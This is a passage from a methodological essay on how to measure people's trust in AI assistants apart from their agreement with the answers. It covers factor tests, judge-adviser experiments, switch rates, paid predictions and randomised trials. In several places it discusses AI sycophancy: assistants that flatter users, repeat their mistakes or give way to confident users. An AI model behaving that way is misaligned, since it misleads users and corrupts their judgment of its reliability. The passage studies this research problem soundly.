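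Some newer scales cover language models more generally. De Duro, Veltri and Golino (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, developed a six-item scale with a cognitive and an affective part, using 1,000 American respondents. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, surveyed people in China and the United States and found four factors: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Separating affective trust from trust in competence should make halo effects easier to see. But both scales were built to measure general attitudes to the technology, so researchers comparing two assistants would have to adapt and revalidate them.

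### Testing whether trust and agreement are distinct

To test whether trust is distinct from agreement, researchers have to measure both; finding several factors within trust isn't enough. They might add three or more items about agreement, such as "The answer matched what I already thought", and run a confirmatory factor analysis, in which they specify in advance which items belong to which underlying quantity. If a model with one factor fits as well as a model with two, the questionnaire hasn't separated trust from agreement.

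Two factors can fit the data better than one and still be almost identical. The Fornell-Larcker criterion checks for this by comparing the correlation between the factors with how well each factor explains its own items. For each factor, researchers take the square root of the average share of its items' variance that it explains. The correlation should be lower than both square roots. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tried to separate benevolence from integrity in an eleven-item trust scale, but the two factors failed this test. They correlated at 0.966, while the square roots were only 0.814 and 0.899, so the paper merged the two factors.

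The heterotrait-monotrait ratio divides the average correlation between trust items and agreement items by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each set. If trust items correlate with one another at 0.70, agreement items at 0.65, and items from different sets at 0.60, the ratio is 0.60/√(0.70 × 0.65), or 0.89. Researchers usually want it below 0.85, or 0.90 for closely related ideas, so these scales would fail the stricter limit and barely meet the looser one.

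A raw correlation understates how close two quantities are, because random error weakens it. Suppose trust and agreement scores correlate at 0.78, with reliabilities of 0.88 and 0.85. The estimated correlation between the underlying quantities is

0.78 / √(0.88 × 0.85) = 0.90.

The two quantities would then share about 81% of their variance, rather than the 61% calculated from the raw correlation. With 300 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected correlation would run from about 0.85 to 0.95, if we treat the reliabilities as known. If each scale had three equally good items, the square roots of the average variance extracted would be about 0.84 and 0.81. The scales would fail the Fornell-Larcker test because both values are below the corrected correlation of about 0.90.

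Shared response habits would explain little of the result if they accounted for 10% of the variance in each score. They would add 0.10 to the correlation, but they would also make each scale look more reliable than it is. Removing both effects would lower the estimate only from 0.90 to 0.89.

Neither figure shows why the two quantities are so close. Users might infer reliability from agreement, the items might be badly worded, or convincing answers might lead people both to trust the assistant and to change their minds. Researchers could also make the reverse mistake and assume that agreement has little effect on trust because the two measures are distinct. If agreement raises trust by half a standard deviation, a substantial effect, in an experiment where half the answers agree with the user, the correlation between agreement and trust is only about 0.24, which is low enough to pass every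 test of distinctness.

A multitrait-multimethod design shows more clearly how much the measurement method affects the scores. Researchers measure both trust and agreement in at least two ways. For trust, they could combine ratings of statements with an estimate of how many questions the assistant would get right. For agreement, they could combine the user's own rating with an independent comparison of the answer and the user's earlier position. If the two trust measures correlate at 0.45 but rated trust correlates with rated agreement at 0.78, the rating format affects the scores more than the quantity it is supposed to measure.

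Tests of measurement invariance check whether questionnaire items work the same way for different groups. Here, the groups should be users whom the assistant agreed with and users whom it didn't, preferably assigned at random. The tests get stricter in three stages, checking first whether the items form the same factors in both groups, then whether each item depends on its factor equally strongly, and finally whether people with the same underlying trust give the same average answer to each item.

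Testing the last requirement can reveal a direct effect of agreement on an item. Suppose people in the two groups who seem equally trusting on the other items average 5.6 and 4.9 for "considerate". Agreement has then raised that item's score without a matching rise in trust, and the researcher can drop the item or adjust for the difference. But if agreement raises every item by the same proportion as real trust would, the test won't detect the effect, and the researcher will count the whole increase as trust.

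### Adding agreement as a control

Researchers often try to solve the problem by asking users how much the assistant agreed with them and controlling for the answer in a regression. In effect, they compare trust in different assistants among users who reported equal agreement. This works best when agreement differs between the groups by chance. If one assistant happened to get more users who already held the correct view, it would agree with its users more often without being any better, and the adjustment could make the comparison fairer.

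Controlling for agreement works only if agreement is measured accurately. Suppose trust depends only on agreement, and two assistants differ only in how often they agree with users. If the agreement rating has a reliability of 0.85 within each group, a regression that controls for it will still show 15% of the difference in trust as an effect of the assistants themselves. With a reliability of 0.5, which is plausible for a single vague item, that share rises to half.

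A more serious problem is that users rate agreement after reading the answer. Suppose two assistants each correct a mistaken belief held by 100 users. One gives good evidence and convinces 60 of them, while the other only states the correct answer and convinces 20. Users who are convinced rate trust at 6 out of 7, and everyone else gives 4, so the averages are 5.2 and 4.4. Controlling for whether users agree afterwards removes this difference, and with it the benefit of giving evidence, because convinced users give both assistants a 6 and unconvinced users give both a 4.

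This is a realistic concern because an assistant's replies can change users' opinions, as they did in the experiments on personal conflicts. A user persuaded by a critical assistant might reasonably say that it agreed with them, if they compare its reply with their current opinion, or that it disagreed, if they compare it with their original one.

Trust can also affect perceived agreement. A user who likes an assistant may read a vague reply as support, much as people read neutral replies about their conflicts as approval. If one assistant earns more trust through better answers, and that trust makes people see more agreement, controlling for perceived agreement will remove part of its deserved advantage in trust.

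Controlling for perceived agreement is also wrong when the goal is to measure how agreement affects trust. If an experimenter instructs an assistant to agree and trust rises as a result, the control removes much of that effect, and agreement may then seem to hardly matter.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by recording each user's position before the conversation, as Naveed and Fain did, and having someone else judge whether the answer matches it. Users' own ratings of agreement are still useful for checking whether they noticed the difference between two versions. Adjusting trust ratings for the judged match can overcorrect, because it removes the warranted part of agreement's effect on trust along with the unwarranted part.

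### Better items and their limits

One way to give users less room to answer from a general impression is to ask them to identify a statement in the answer that is wrong or that they would want to check. Agreement influenced the specific judgments of Koehler's scientists less than their general ones, which gives some reason to expect an improvement. But people may look harder for errors in an answer they dislike. Researchers should therefore check the errors users report, because a count alone could just measure how motivated users were to complain.

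Another approach is to ask users how many of ten new questions on the same subject the assistant would answer correctly. Users then have to think beyond the answer in front of them, and researchers can compare their estimates with the assistant's real record. Researchers can also compare the effect of agreement on these estimates with the warranted agreement effect. In the earlier example of a user who is right 70% of the time, the estimate should be about 7.7 out of ten after an agreement and 7.3 after a disagreement. If such users average 8 and 6 instead, the gap is 2 points rather than 0.4, about five times as large as it should be.

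For contested subjects, researchers could ask users whether someone with the opposite view would find the answer fair. This might help users notice what a one-sided answer left out, which participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues apparently failed to do. Researchers can check users' predictions by showing the answer to people who hold the opposite view. The question doesn't suit matters of fact, because a correct answer about vaccines may seem unfair to someone who rejects the evidence, while an evasive answer may please everyone.

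Better wording can reduce a, g and r, the unwanted weights in the model, but it can't correct the user's judgment, T. The user who believes that vaccines cause autism might carefully check the evasive reply for errors and find none, because it never contradicted anything they believed. They might sincerely expect that assistant to get nine of the next ten vaccine questions right, and the one that corrected them to get four. Even if flattery, habit and confusion about the wording affected neither estimate, the user would still have ranked the assistants in the wrong order.

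## Measuring trust by whether people follow advice

Researchers can avoid the problems of questionnaire wording by watching what people do with an assistant's answers. The usual method is the judge-adviser experiment. A participant (the judge) answers a question alone, sees advice from a person or a program, and then answers again. The change in their answer shows how much the advice influenced them.

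### Weight on advice

For numerical answers, the standard measure is

weight on advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer).

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives the example of a student who thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then sees an adviser's estimate of 1830. If the student's final answer is 1885, the weight is (1885 − 1905)/(1830 − 1905), or 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so averaging the two estimates would have brought the student closer to the correct year.

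In Yaniv's first experiment, 30 students dated 15 historical events, and the average weight was also 0.27. The weight was 0.3 or less in 58% of cases and 0.7 or more in 22%, so the average combines many answers that barely moved toward the advice with some that moved most of the way.

Now suppose the adviser had also said 1905. If the student sticks to 1905, the weight is 0/0, which is undefined. The student may have become much surer of the date and may think better of the adviser, but the researcher has to leave the question out. Near-agreement also causes trouble, because if the adviser says 1904, the weight is 0 when the student keeps 1905 and 1 when the student changes to 1904.

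Weight on advice therefore leaves out answers that match the participant's view, so it can't control for agreement. That would require comparing matching and non-matching answers of equal quality. If one assistant agrees with users on 80% of questions and another on 50%, the researcher is also comparing their influence on different sets of questions, because the measure covers only the questions where each one disagreed.

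Asking people how confident they are lets researchers measure an adviser's influence even when the adviser agrees with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) had people judge which of two boxes held more dots, using a scale from "100% sure left" to "100% sure right". Participants marked the scale before and after hearing an adviser.

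A confidence scale also lets researchers compare people's reactions with what a rational person would do. Someone who is 70% sure, and knows that an independent adviser is right 80% of the time, should become 90% sure after an agreement and 37% sure after a disagreement. If their confidence rises by 20 points after agreement but falls by only 10 after disagreement, they are giving disagreement too little weight. The scale works less well for people who start out 95% sure, because agreement can hardly raise their confidence.

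### Match rate and switch rate

When people choose between fixed options, researchers can count how often the final answer matches the assistant's. This match rate includes people who agreed with the assistant from the start. The switch rate is the share of initially disagreeing users who adopt the assistant's answer. The two measures can rank assistants in opposite orders, as in this invented example, which assumes that users always keep their answer when the assistant agrees.

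| | Agreeable assistant | Independent assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 100 |
| Assistant agreed with the user's first answer | 80 | 50 |
| Assistant disagreed | 20 | 50 |
| User switched to the assistant's answer | 5 | 25 |
| Match rate | 85% | 75% |
| Switch rate | 25% | 50% |

The agreeable assistant would have a match rate of 80% even if nobody took its advice. Some recent studies therefore count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. For example, one analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses the 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

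The switch rate still depends on which questions the assistant disagrees about. Suppose users switch 70% of the time when they are unsure of their first answer and 10% of the time when they are confident. An assistant that contradicts them only when they are unsure will have a switch rate of 70%. One that contradicts them equally often in both situations will have a rate of 40%, even though users treat the two assistants identically. A sycophantic assistant that gives way to confident users could therefore get a high switch rate. Researchers can prevent this by having both assistants give the same advice on the same questions.

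### Distant advice and agreeing advisers

Weight on advice can't show the effect of full agreement, but it can show how people respond as advice gets further from their own view. In Yaniv's second experiment, 48 students received real estimates from other people. Near estimates were on average 24 years from the student's own answer, and far ones 94 years. Students who knew more history gave near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice 0.17. Students who knew less showed no clear pattern, with weights of 0.44 for near advice and 0.49 for far advice. In a third experiment, where a computer generated the advice at set distances, the weight fell with distance in both groups, by 0.08.

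Some of this discounting is reasonable. The more knowledgeable students were off by 35 years on average, so an estimate 94 years from theirs was probably bad. The others were off by 64 years, so they had less reason to be suspicious. Weight is also a proportion, so a lower weight doesn't have to mean a smaller change. Using the average distances for all students, the more knowledgeable ones moved about 8 years towards near advice and 16 years towards far advice.

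Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 346 results from 129 datasets in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The 16-point difference between low and high quality matches the drop in weight from near to far advice among Yaniv's more knowledgeable students. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in many ways, but the distance between advice and a person's own opinion can evidently matter about as much as a description of the adviser.

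Agreement also makes people more confident in their own answers. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009), participants estimated the calories in foods, saw three other people's estimates and could then revise their own. They read on half the trials that the three estimates came at random from a pool of 100, and on the rest that the estimates were among the closest in the pool to the participant's own. *Echo Chamber Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes these details.

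Participants knew that these close estimates would agree with them whatever the truth was. Yet seeing them raised participants' confidence, whereas seeing the random estimates did not. Participants were willing to bet on their final answer in 58% of cases after the close estimates and 42% after the random ones. Yaniv and colleagues found that people were more confident in their less accurate judgments. A study that recorded only how far people moved towards the advice would have missed these differences in confidence, because people who see their own opinion repeated have little reason to move.

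### Judging a model by how often it agrees

Lu and Yin (2021) solved the problem of unequal questions by separating the experience of agreement from the measurement of reliance. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, 301 people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. They could earn a dollar if a randomly chosen final answer was correct, but received no feedback along the way.

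People in a pilot study had been confident about the first 20 questions. Each participant saw one of three models, which matched the pilot group's majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these questions. All three were right 70% of the time. On the last ten questions, which people found hard, the models made identical predictions.

Participants who had seen more agreement relied more on the model for those last ten questions, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The difference between the 40% and 100% groups was 0.49 standard deviations in the switch rate and 0.34 in the match rate. The match rate is a fair measure here because everybody saw the same advice on the same questions. Participants who had seen more agreement also thought the model was more accurate, competent and reliable.

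This inference would have been sensible if people's confident answers had nearly always been right. But the majority was wrong on six of the first 20 questions, so the model that always sided with it made the same six mistakes, and participants had no way to find this out.

In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 questions that the model had answered either 50% or 80% of them correctly. After that, how much participants relied on the model depended on the accuracy figure they were given, and its agreement with them no longer had a detectable effect.

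Feedback was less effective in the dots task. In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung gave 46 people four advisers, who were right on either 80% or 60% of trials and agreed with the participant on either 80% or 60%. Half the participants heard a beep whenever their own final answer was wrong. This group's trust ratings depended mainly on the advisers' accuracy, but were still higher for advisers who agreed more. Feedback may have been less effective here because participants had to work out four advisers' accuracy from beeps over hundreds of trials, whereas Lu and Yin's participants saw a single percentage.

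Without the beeps, ratings depended on agreement and showed no detectable effect of accuracy. Rating advisers this way was a serious mistake. When the accurate adviser, who often disagreed, agreed with a participant, the participant's first answer was about 92% likely to be correct. When the inaccurate adviser, who usually agreed, did so, the probability was 69%, slightly lower than before the participant heard any advice.

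This group's behaviour reflected advisers' accuracy somewhat better than their ratings did. Advisers' influence on their confidence increased with accuracy as well as agreement, though the effect of accuracy only just reached significance. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback, so they lose more trust in an adviser who contradicts them when they feel sure of their answer. This can help them tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, as long as they are usually right when they feel sure.

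### Assistants that are consistently wrong

In their study of consistently wrong assistants, Jones and colleagues had participants answer 30 questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, then discuss five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. Over the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In all three conditions, it agreed with the participant's first answer on exactly two of the four questions, so agreement gave no clue to how often the model was right.

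The model always disagreed on the fifth question, so the results are switch rates. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was a question the participant felt unsure about. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not.

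| Fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Model right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (first experiment) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (second experiment) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct (third experiment) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct (third experiment) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

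With feedback, people relied much less on the model that had always been wrong. Without feedback, its record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The third experiment randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so differences between the people in separate experiments can't explain its results.

People who judge a model by agreement would behave like the participants without feedback, because the reliable and unreliable models had agreed with those participants equally often. This result fits Lu and Yin's findings but doesn't confirm them, since people who ignored the earlier conversations would have behaved the same way.

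Participants may have noticed a difference in accuracy that their behaviour didn't show. In the second experiment, they rated how often the model had said something incorrect, from 1 to 7. They gave the reliable model 3.0 and the unreliable one 4.0 without seeing the correct answers, yet they switched to both models' answers about equally often. Their ratings were therefore more sensitive to accuracy than their behaviour was, the reverse of what Pescetelli and Yeung found. This may be partly because switch rates near 90% left little room for a difference.

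### What else makes people switch

The switch rate can show reliance that people don't report, as when participants in the first experiment followed a model they had rated as unreliable. When researchers know the correct answers, they can also separate good switches from bad ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and final conversations in which the model disagreed, and found that people switched 81% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. A high average trust rating would not show how poorly people distinguished good advice from bad.

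But people also switch for reasons that have little to do with trust in the assistant, most obviously because they are unsure of their own answer. Without feedback, the model that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of people who felt unsure and 48% of those who felt confident. To allow for guessing, Jones and colleagues compare the switch rate with (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. By this formula, someone with no confidence would switch by chance half the time, and someone who was certain would never do so. The correction depends on people estimating their own confidence accurately.

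A persuasive argument can also make people switch even if they think little of its source. In the third experiment, some participants received only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer. When all four earlier messages had been right and participants had seen the answers, 25% followed the fifth. A model with the same record persuaded 67% by conversation. The extra influence came from the conversation, but the switch rate doesn't show whether the arguments were good, misleading or ingratiating.

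Flattery may partly explain why people are persuaded by a model that disagrees with them. Jones and colleagues classified the tactics models used in these disagreements. After allowing for other tactics, the odds of persuading the participant were 1.83 times as high in conversations that included flattery. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so a model may have praised people who were already starting to agree. Still, counting only disagreements doesn't rule out sycophancy, since an assistant can contradict a user's answer while praising the user's intelligence.

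Effort also affects whether people follow advice. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were less likely to switch, and nobody in these four experiments earned money for being right. A bored participant can accept the assistant's answer just to finish sooner. People may also use advice to share responsibility for a decision. Yaniv cites research on accountants, who seek advice on complex audits partly so they can justify their conclusions.

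Higher stakes could increase or reduce reliance on advice, because they give people more reason both to seek another opinion and to check it. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) found that game show contestants' estimates improved little after advice. It suggests that laboratory experiments may not represent decisions made in public for high stakes. Two assistants tested at different stakes could therefore have different switch rates even if users trust them equally.

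### Paying people to predict accuracy

The questionnaire item on how many new questions an assistant would get right also avoids several of these problems, especially if researchers pay participants for accurate predictions. Participants don't have to give up their own answer, so their uncertainty about a particular question matters less. They also can't earn more by overrating an assistant they like.

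The payment has to reward honesty. For example, a researcher could pay a dollar minus the square of the prediction error, counting a correct answer as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Someone who thinks the assistant has a 70% chance of being right would expect to lose 21 cents by saying 70%, 30 cents by saying 100%, and more than 21 cents by giving any other number.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) shows that such predictions are practical to collect. In the experiment, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions and predicted another person's or an AI's score on each set, with a bonus for accurate predictions. Without feedback, people expected the AI to outscore them by 3.0 points and another person to outscore them by 0.8. With feedback, they made most of the adjustment to their predictions within four to six sets. The experiment did not vary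 agreement, so it can't show whether agreement affects paid predictions less than it affects ratings.

Asking people how accurate they expect an AI to be can also help explain why they follow its advice. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), participants read transcripts of a television game show and guessed which of three contestants was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess and could keep their own or switch. When the AI was right only 20% of the time and participants didn't know this, switching left them less accurate than they had been alone. The researchers also asked people how accurate they expected the AI to be, with and without payment, and concluded that people relied on it too much because they overestimated its accuracy. The rate of switching alone could not have distinguished this explanation from laziness or self-doubt.

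Payment gives people a reason to report their beliefs honestly, but it doesn't make those beliefs correct. In *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking*, Leong and Zaki (2017) had people bet on advisers who predicted a stock's performance. Despite repeated feedback, participants bet on the advisers more often than the advisers' records justified. People who judge an assistant by how often it agrees with them could likewise sincerely overestimate its accuracy.

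Paid predictions also require questions with known answers, so they can't directly measure trust in advice about a quarrel or a four-day week. For personal conflicts, researchers could instead pay people to predict whether an assistant would give the same verdict if the other party told the story, then check by giving the assistant that party's version.

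## Experiments that vary agreement separately from answer quality

Whether researchers collect ratings, switches or paid predictions, they need two conditions that differ only in whether the answer agrees with the user. The agreement effect is the difference between the rating a person gives an answer that matches their position and the rating they would give the same answer if it didn't. Researchers can't observe both ratings, because the answer either matches the person's position or doesn't, so they can only estimate the average difference from comparable cases.

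Records of people's choices rarely separate agreement from answer quality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded 18,060 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies. The crowdworkers chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral one. This suggests that the crowdworkers often preferred agreement because it was correct. But the replies in each pair also differed in length, detail and style, and sorting the pairs by whether the user's claim was valid doesn't remove those differences.

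Researchers use three kinds of experiments to better isolate the effect of agreement. They show the same answer to people who disagree with each other, write two versions of an answer with opposite conclusions, or let the user answer first and then randomly assign whether the assistant's answer matches the user's.

### One answer, opposed raters

If both sides read the same answer, the answer itself can't explain why they rate it differently. Kahan and colleagues used this approach with their fictional professors. In the much larger experiment behind Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of the political slant of anonymous answers from 24 language models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Stanford GSB, the business school of one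 of the researchers, reports that users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

If people judged slant only by their own politics, the two parties would have accused the models of opposite biases. The agreement effect can therefore explain why the parties' judgments differed, but not why they overlapped.

Even that difference may have another cause, such as one group giving lower ratings to everything. Researchers can rule this out by showing both groups a second answer with the opposite conclusion. Suppose supporters of a four-day week give 5.2 to an answer in favour and 4.0 to one against, while opponents give 4.6 and 4.8. Supporters prefer the answer they agree with by 1.2 points and opponents by 0.2. The average of the two, 0.7, is the agreement effect. Averaged across both groups, the answer in favour also rates 0.5 points higher than the one against,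 and this difference is separate from the agreement effect.

This calculation assumes that agreement matters equally to both groups and that they judge quality the same way. Researchers can't assign people their opinions, so the groups may also differ in how much they know.

### Two versions of one answer

Researchers can also vary the answer while keeping the rater the same. Giving the assistant a new personality, as Naveed and Fain did, changes its tone and content along with its agreement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a more careful method. A language model rewrote an ordinary answer to make it more sycophantic, then rewrote that version to remove the sycophancy. People compared the two rewrites, so any general habits of the rewriting model should have affected both.

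Three people judged each of 100 pairs, and a majority chose the sycophantic version in about half of them. With so few pairs, the true figure could be between about 40% and 60%. The language models tested as judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of cases.

People may still care about agreement with their own views. The researchers generated the opinions in the questions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", so the raters saw an assistant agree with somebody else. Also, the paper's example of a sycophantic rewrite praises the user's question about exercise without endorsing any opinion. The 50% figure is most useful as a baseline for testing people who hold the opinions themselves. If they chose the same sycophantic versions 65% of the time, the extra 15 points would come from holding those opinions.

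The smallest possible change is a single word, such as "greater" or "less" in Thaler's messages about the truth. Compared with messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, participants thought messages that suited their party were 3.7 percentage points more likely to be true, and messages that didn't were 4.8 points less likely. Agreement therefore seems to raise belief in a message about as much as disagreement lowers it. But an assistant's answer usually contains several paragraphs of argument, most of which have to change when the conclusion does.

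### Answers drawn after the user commits

When a question has a known answer, researchers can record the user's choice first and then draw the assistant's answer at random. *Psychology of advisor choice*, a chapter of Jaquiery's thesis, reports an experiment that builds on the dots task of Pescetelli and Yeung. A program adjusted the difficulty to keep participants right about 71% of the time. The first simulated adviser agreed with 84% of their correct answers and 61% of their incorrect ones, and the second agreed with 66% and 17%. Both advisers were therefore right 70.9% of the time, but the first agreed with participants on 77.3% of trials and the second on 51.8%.

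When the 50 participants could choose an adviser, they picked the more agreeable one 61% of the time. This preference was modest, and smaller than their preference for whichever adviser appeared at the top of the screen, which they picked 66% of the time.

Although the advisers were equally accurate, agreement from the less agreeable one was more informative. A participant's answer was 90% likely to be right if the less agreeable adviser endorsed it, and 77% likely if the more agreeable one did. If either adviser disagreed, the answer was 50% likely to be right. People who chose the more agreeable adviser would therefore have been less able to tell which of their answers were right.

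Matching the advisers' accuracy also requires controlling how often participants are right. In a later experiment with historical dates, one adviser agreed with 90% of correct answers and 65% of incorrect ones, while the other agreed with 75% and 35%. The two are equally accurate only when the participant is right two-thirds of the time. The more agreeable adviser is less accurate for a participant who is right half the time (62.5% against 70%) and more accurate for one who is right 80% of the time (79% against 73%).

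### A trial of 800 people

*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) applies this approach to AI answers. The researchers registered the trial in May 2026 and don't appear to have published results as of early December. The registration describes the plan and gives one figure from a pilot.

In a planned experiment, 800 American adults will answer 40 multiple-choice questions. On 30 of these, they will choose an answer, see one from an AI, state how likely they think the AI's answer is to be correct, and rate it from zero to five stars. They will earn more for answering accurately and for stating their beliefs honestly.

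To encourage sincere ratings, Caprini and colleagues adapt a method from hiring research, in which employers rate invented CVs knowing that their ratings will determine which real candidates they hear about. In the adapted version, respondents rate each answer by whether they would like an AI assistant to give them that type of answer. The rating therefore measures what people want from an assistant, while their stated belief that an answer is correct comes closer to measuring trust.

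Half the respondents get questions on mathematics and English usage, and half get questions about American demographic groups that people often misjudge. Half see the correct answer before rating the AI's answer, and half see it afterwards. The trial also varies how often the AI repeats a respondent's mistakes. These three choices produce eight groups of 100 people, who give 24,000 ratings in total. The table shows how the survey software picks the AI's answer.

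| Respondent's answer | AI gives the same answer | AI gives the correct answer instead | AI gives a different wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, in all groups | 75% | Impossible | 25% |
| Wrong, high-agreement groups | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| Wrong, low-agreement groups | 25% | 47% | 28% |

For a respondent who is right half the time, the AI agrees with them on 60% of questions in the high-agreement groups and 50% in the low-agreement groups. Its accuracy is almost the same, at 59.5% and 61% respectively.

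Each answer comes with one of ten prewritten explanations and a generic justification for the question, so wrong answers should read about as well as correct ones. This keeps wording from affecting the comparison. But in ordinary use, correct answers may come with better reasons, so the trial may understate how well people can recognise them.

Caprini and colleagues expect to be able to detect a difference of 0.14 standard deviations between wrong answers that agree and wrong answers that disagree, when respondents already know the truth. The smallest effect in their pilot was 0.62 standard deviations. The registration doesn't give the direction of that effect, so the effect isn't yet evidence that people like agreement.

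### What randomisation leaves out

Choosing the assistant's answer at random doesn't randomise what the user knows. The assistant's answer can agree with the user's only if both are right or both are wrong. The next table gives invented average ratings for every possible combination, before and after users learn the correct answer.

| | User's answer | Assistant's answer | Rating before the truth | Rating after the truth |
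|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Correct, agrees | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| B | Right | Wrong, disagrees | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| C | Wrong | Correct, disagrees | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| D | Wrong | Same wrong answer, agrees | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| E | Wrong | Different wrong answer, disagrees | 2.4 | 1.3 |

A question with only two options has no row E. The usual contrasts are then

agreement effect = (A + D)/2 − (B + C)/2

correctness effect = (A + C)/2 − (B + D)/2

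interaction = (A − C) − (D − B).

Before users learn the truth, these come to 1.85, 0.75 and −0.1. The interaction is meant to measure whether agreement matters more when the answer is correct, but it also equals (A + B) − (C + D), the total for users who were right minus the total for users who were wrong. If people who know a subject rate more generously, the interaction will be positive even when agreement matters equally for correct and incorrect answers.

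A worse problem is that the formula can show an agreement effect even when raters don't care about agreement. Suppose such raters give correct answers 4.5 stars and wrong ones 1.5 when they know the answer, and give everything 3 when they don't. A is then 4.5, B is 1.5, and C and D are both 3, so the formula gives an agreement effect of 1.5 stars. This happens because raters who know the right answer also agree with it, so the formula counts some of their preference for correct answers as a preference for agreement.

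Jones and colleagues balanced how often participants were right in the first four questions. Participants could still know more about the questions they had answered correctly, so balancing doesn't solve this problem.

### Comparing one mistake with another

When a question has three or more answer options, researchers can compare D with E. In both, the user and the assistant are wrong, but they differ in whether the assistant makes the same mistake as the user or a different one. In the invented data, ratings given before the correct answer is revealed differ by 1.3 stars between D and E. For raters who don't care about agreement, the difference is zero, as it should be.

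The difference between C and E shows how correctness affects ratings from the same users, because the assistant disagrees with them in both. Before these users are told the correct answer, the difference is only 0.2 stars, so they can hardly tell a correct answer from a wrong one when both differ from their own.

Comparing D with E still assumes that the two wrong answers are equally plausible. Users choose a wrong answer because it looks right to them, whereas a random alternative may look silly to everybody. For example, more people think Australia's capital is Sydney than think it is Perth. Researchers can deal with this by comparing ratings of the same wrong answer, such as how users who chose Sydney and users who chose Perth each rate an assistant that says "Sydney", and then doing the same for an assistant that says "Perth".

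The main analysis that Caprini and colleagues registered adjusts for the question and the respondent, but not for the particular option. It also groups ratings only by whether the AI was correct and whether it agreed, which puts B and E in the same group. If respondents are right half the time, those who were right give 69% of the ratings in that group in the high-agreement condition and 47% in the low-agreement one. With the invented ratings, wrong answers that agree would then appear to have an advantage of 1.7 stars in the high-agreement condition and 1.6 in the low-agreement one, but the advantage among mistaken users is 1.3.

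The trial should still collect enough data for the better comparison. At the same accuracy, it would produce about 4,200 ratings of an AI that repeated the respondent's mistake and 2,340 of an AI that made a different mistake.

The agreement effect for correct answers is still unknown, because the 1.8-star difference between A and C compares people who knew the answer with people who didn't. B and E give a rough estimate of the effect of knowledge, since the assistant is wrong and disagrees with both groups. Knowledgeable users rate it 0.6 stars lower, but we can't tell from these ratings whether knowledge has the same effect when the answer is correct. If knowledge also lowers ratings of correct answers by 0.6, the agreement effect is 2.4 stars. If it raises them by 0.6, the effect is 1.2.

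### Before and after the truth

A mistaken user who gives 3.7 stars to an assistant that repeats the mistake may believe the answer is correct. That explanation no longer applies once users know the truth, and in the invented data the rating advantage of repeating the mistake then falls from 1.3 stars to 0.3. Misjudging the answer would account for about 1.0 star of the original difference, and the other 0.3 could come from wanting agreement for its own sake.

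Caprini and colleagues treat ratings given after people learn the truth as preferences, and ratings given before they learn it as the kind people normally give when they evaluate AI answers. Different people supply the two sets, so nobody has to defend an earlier rating.

Respondents' stated beliefs can help check how much of the fall misjudgment explains. In the invented data, after learning the truth, mistaken users rate a correct answer 2.7 stars higher than a wrong answer different from their own. If they had previously thought their own answer was 65% likely to be correct and the other wrong answer 28% likely, that difference of 37 percentage points would be worth 0.37 × 2.7, or 1.0 star, and misjudgment would explain the whole fall. If the difference were only 10 points, misjudgment would explain about 0.3 stars, and the remaining 0.7 might be a pleasure in agreement that disappears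 when people discover they were wrong.

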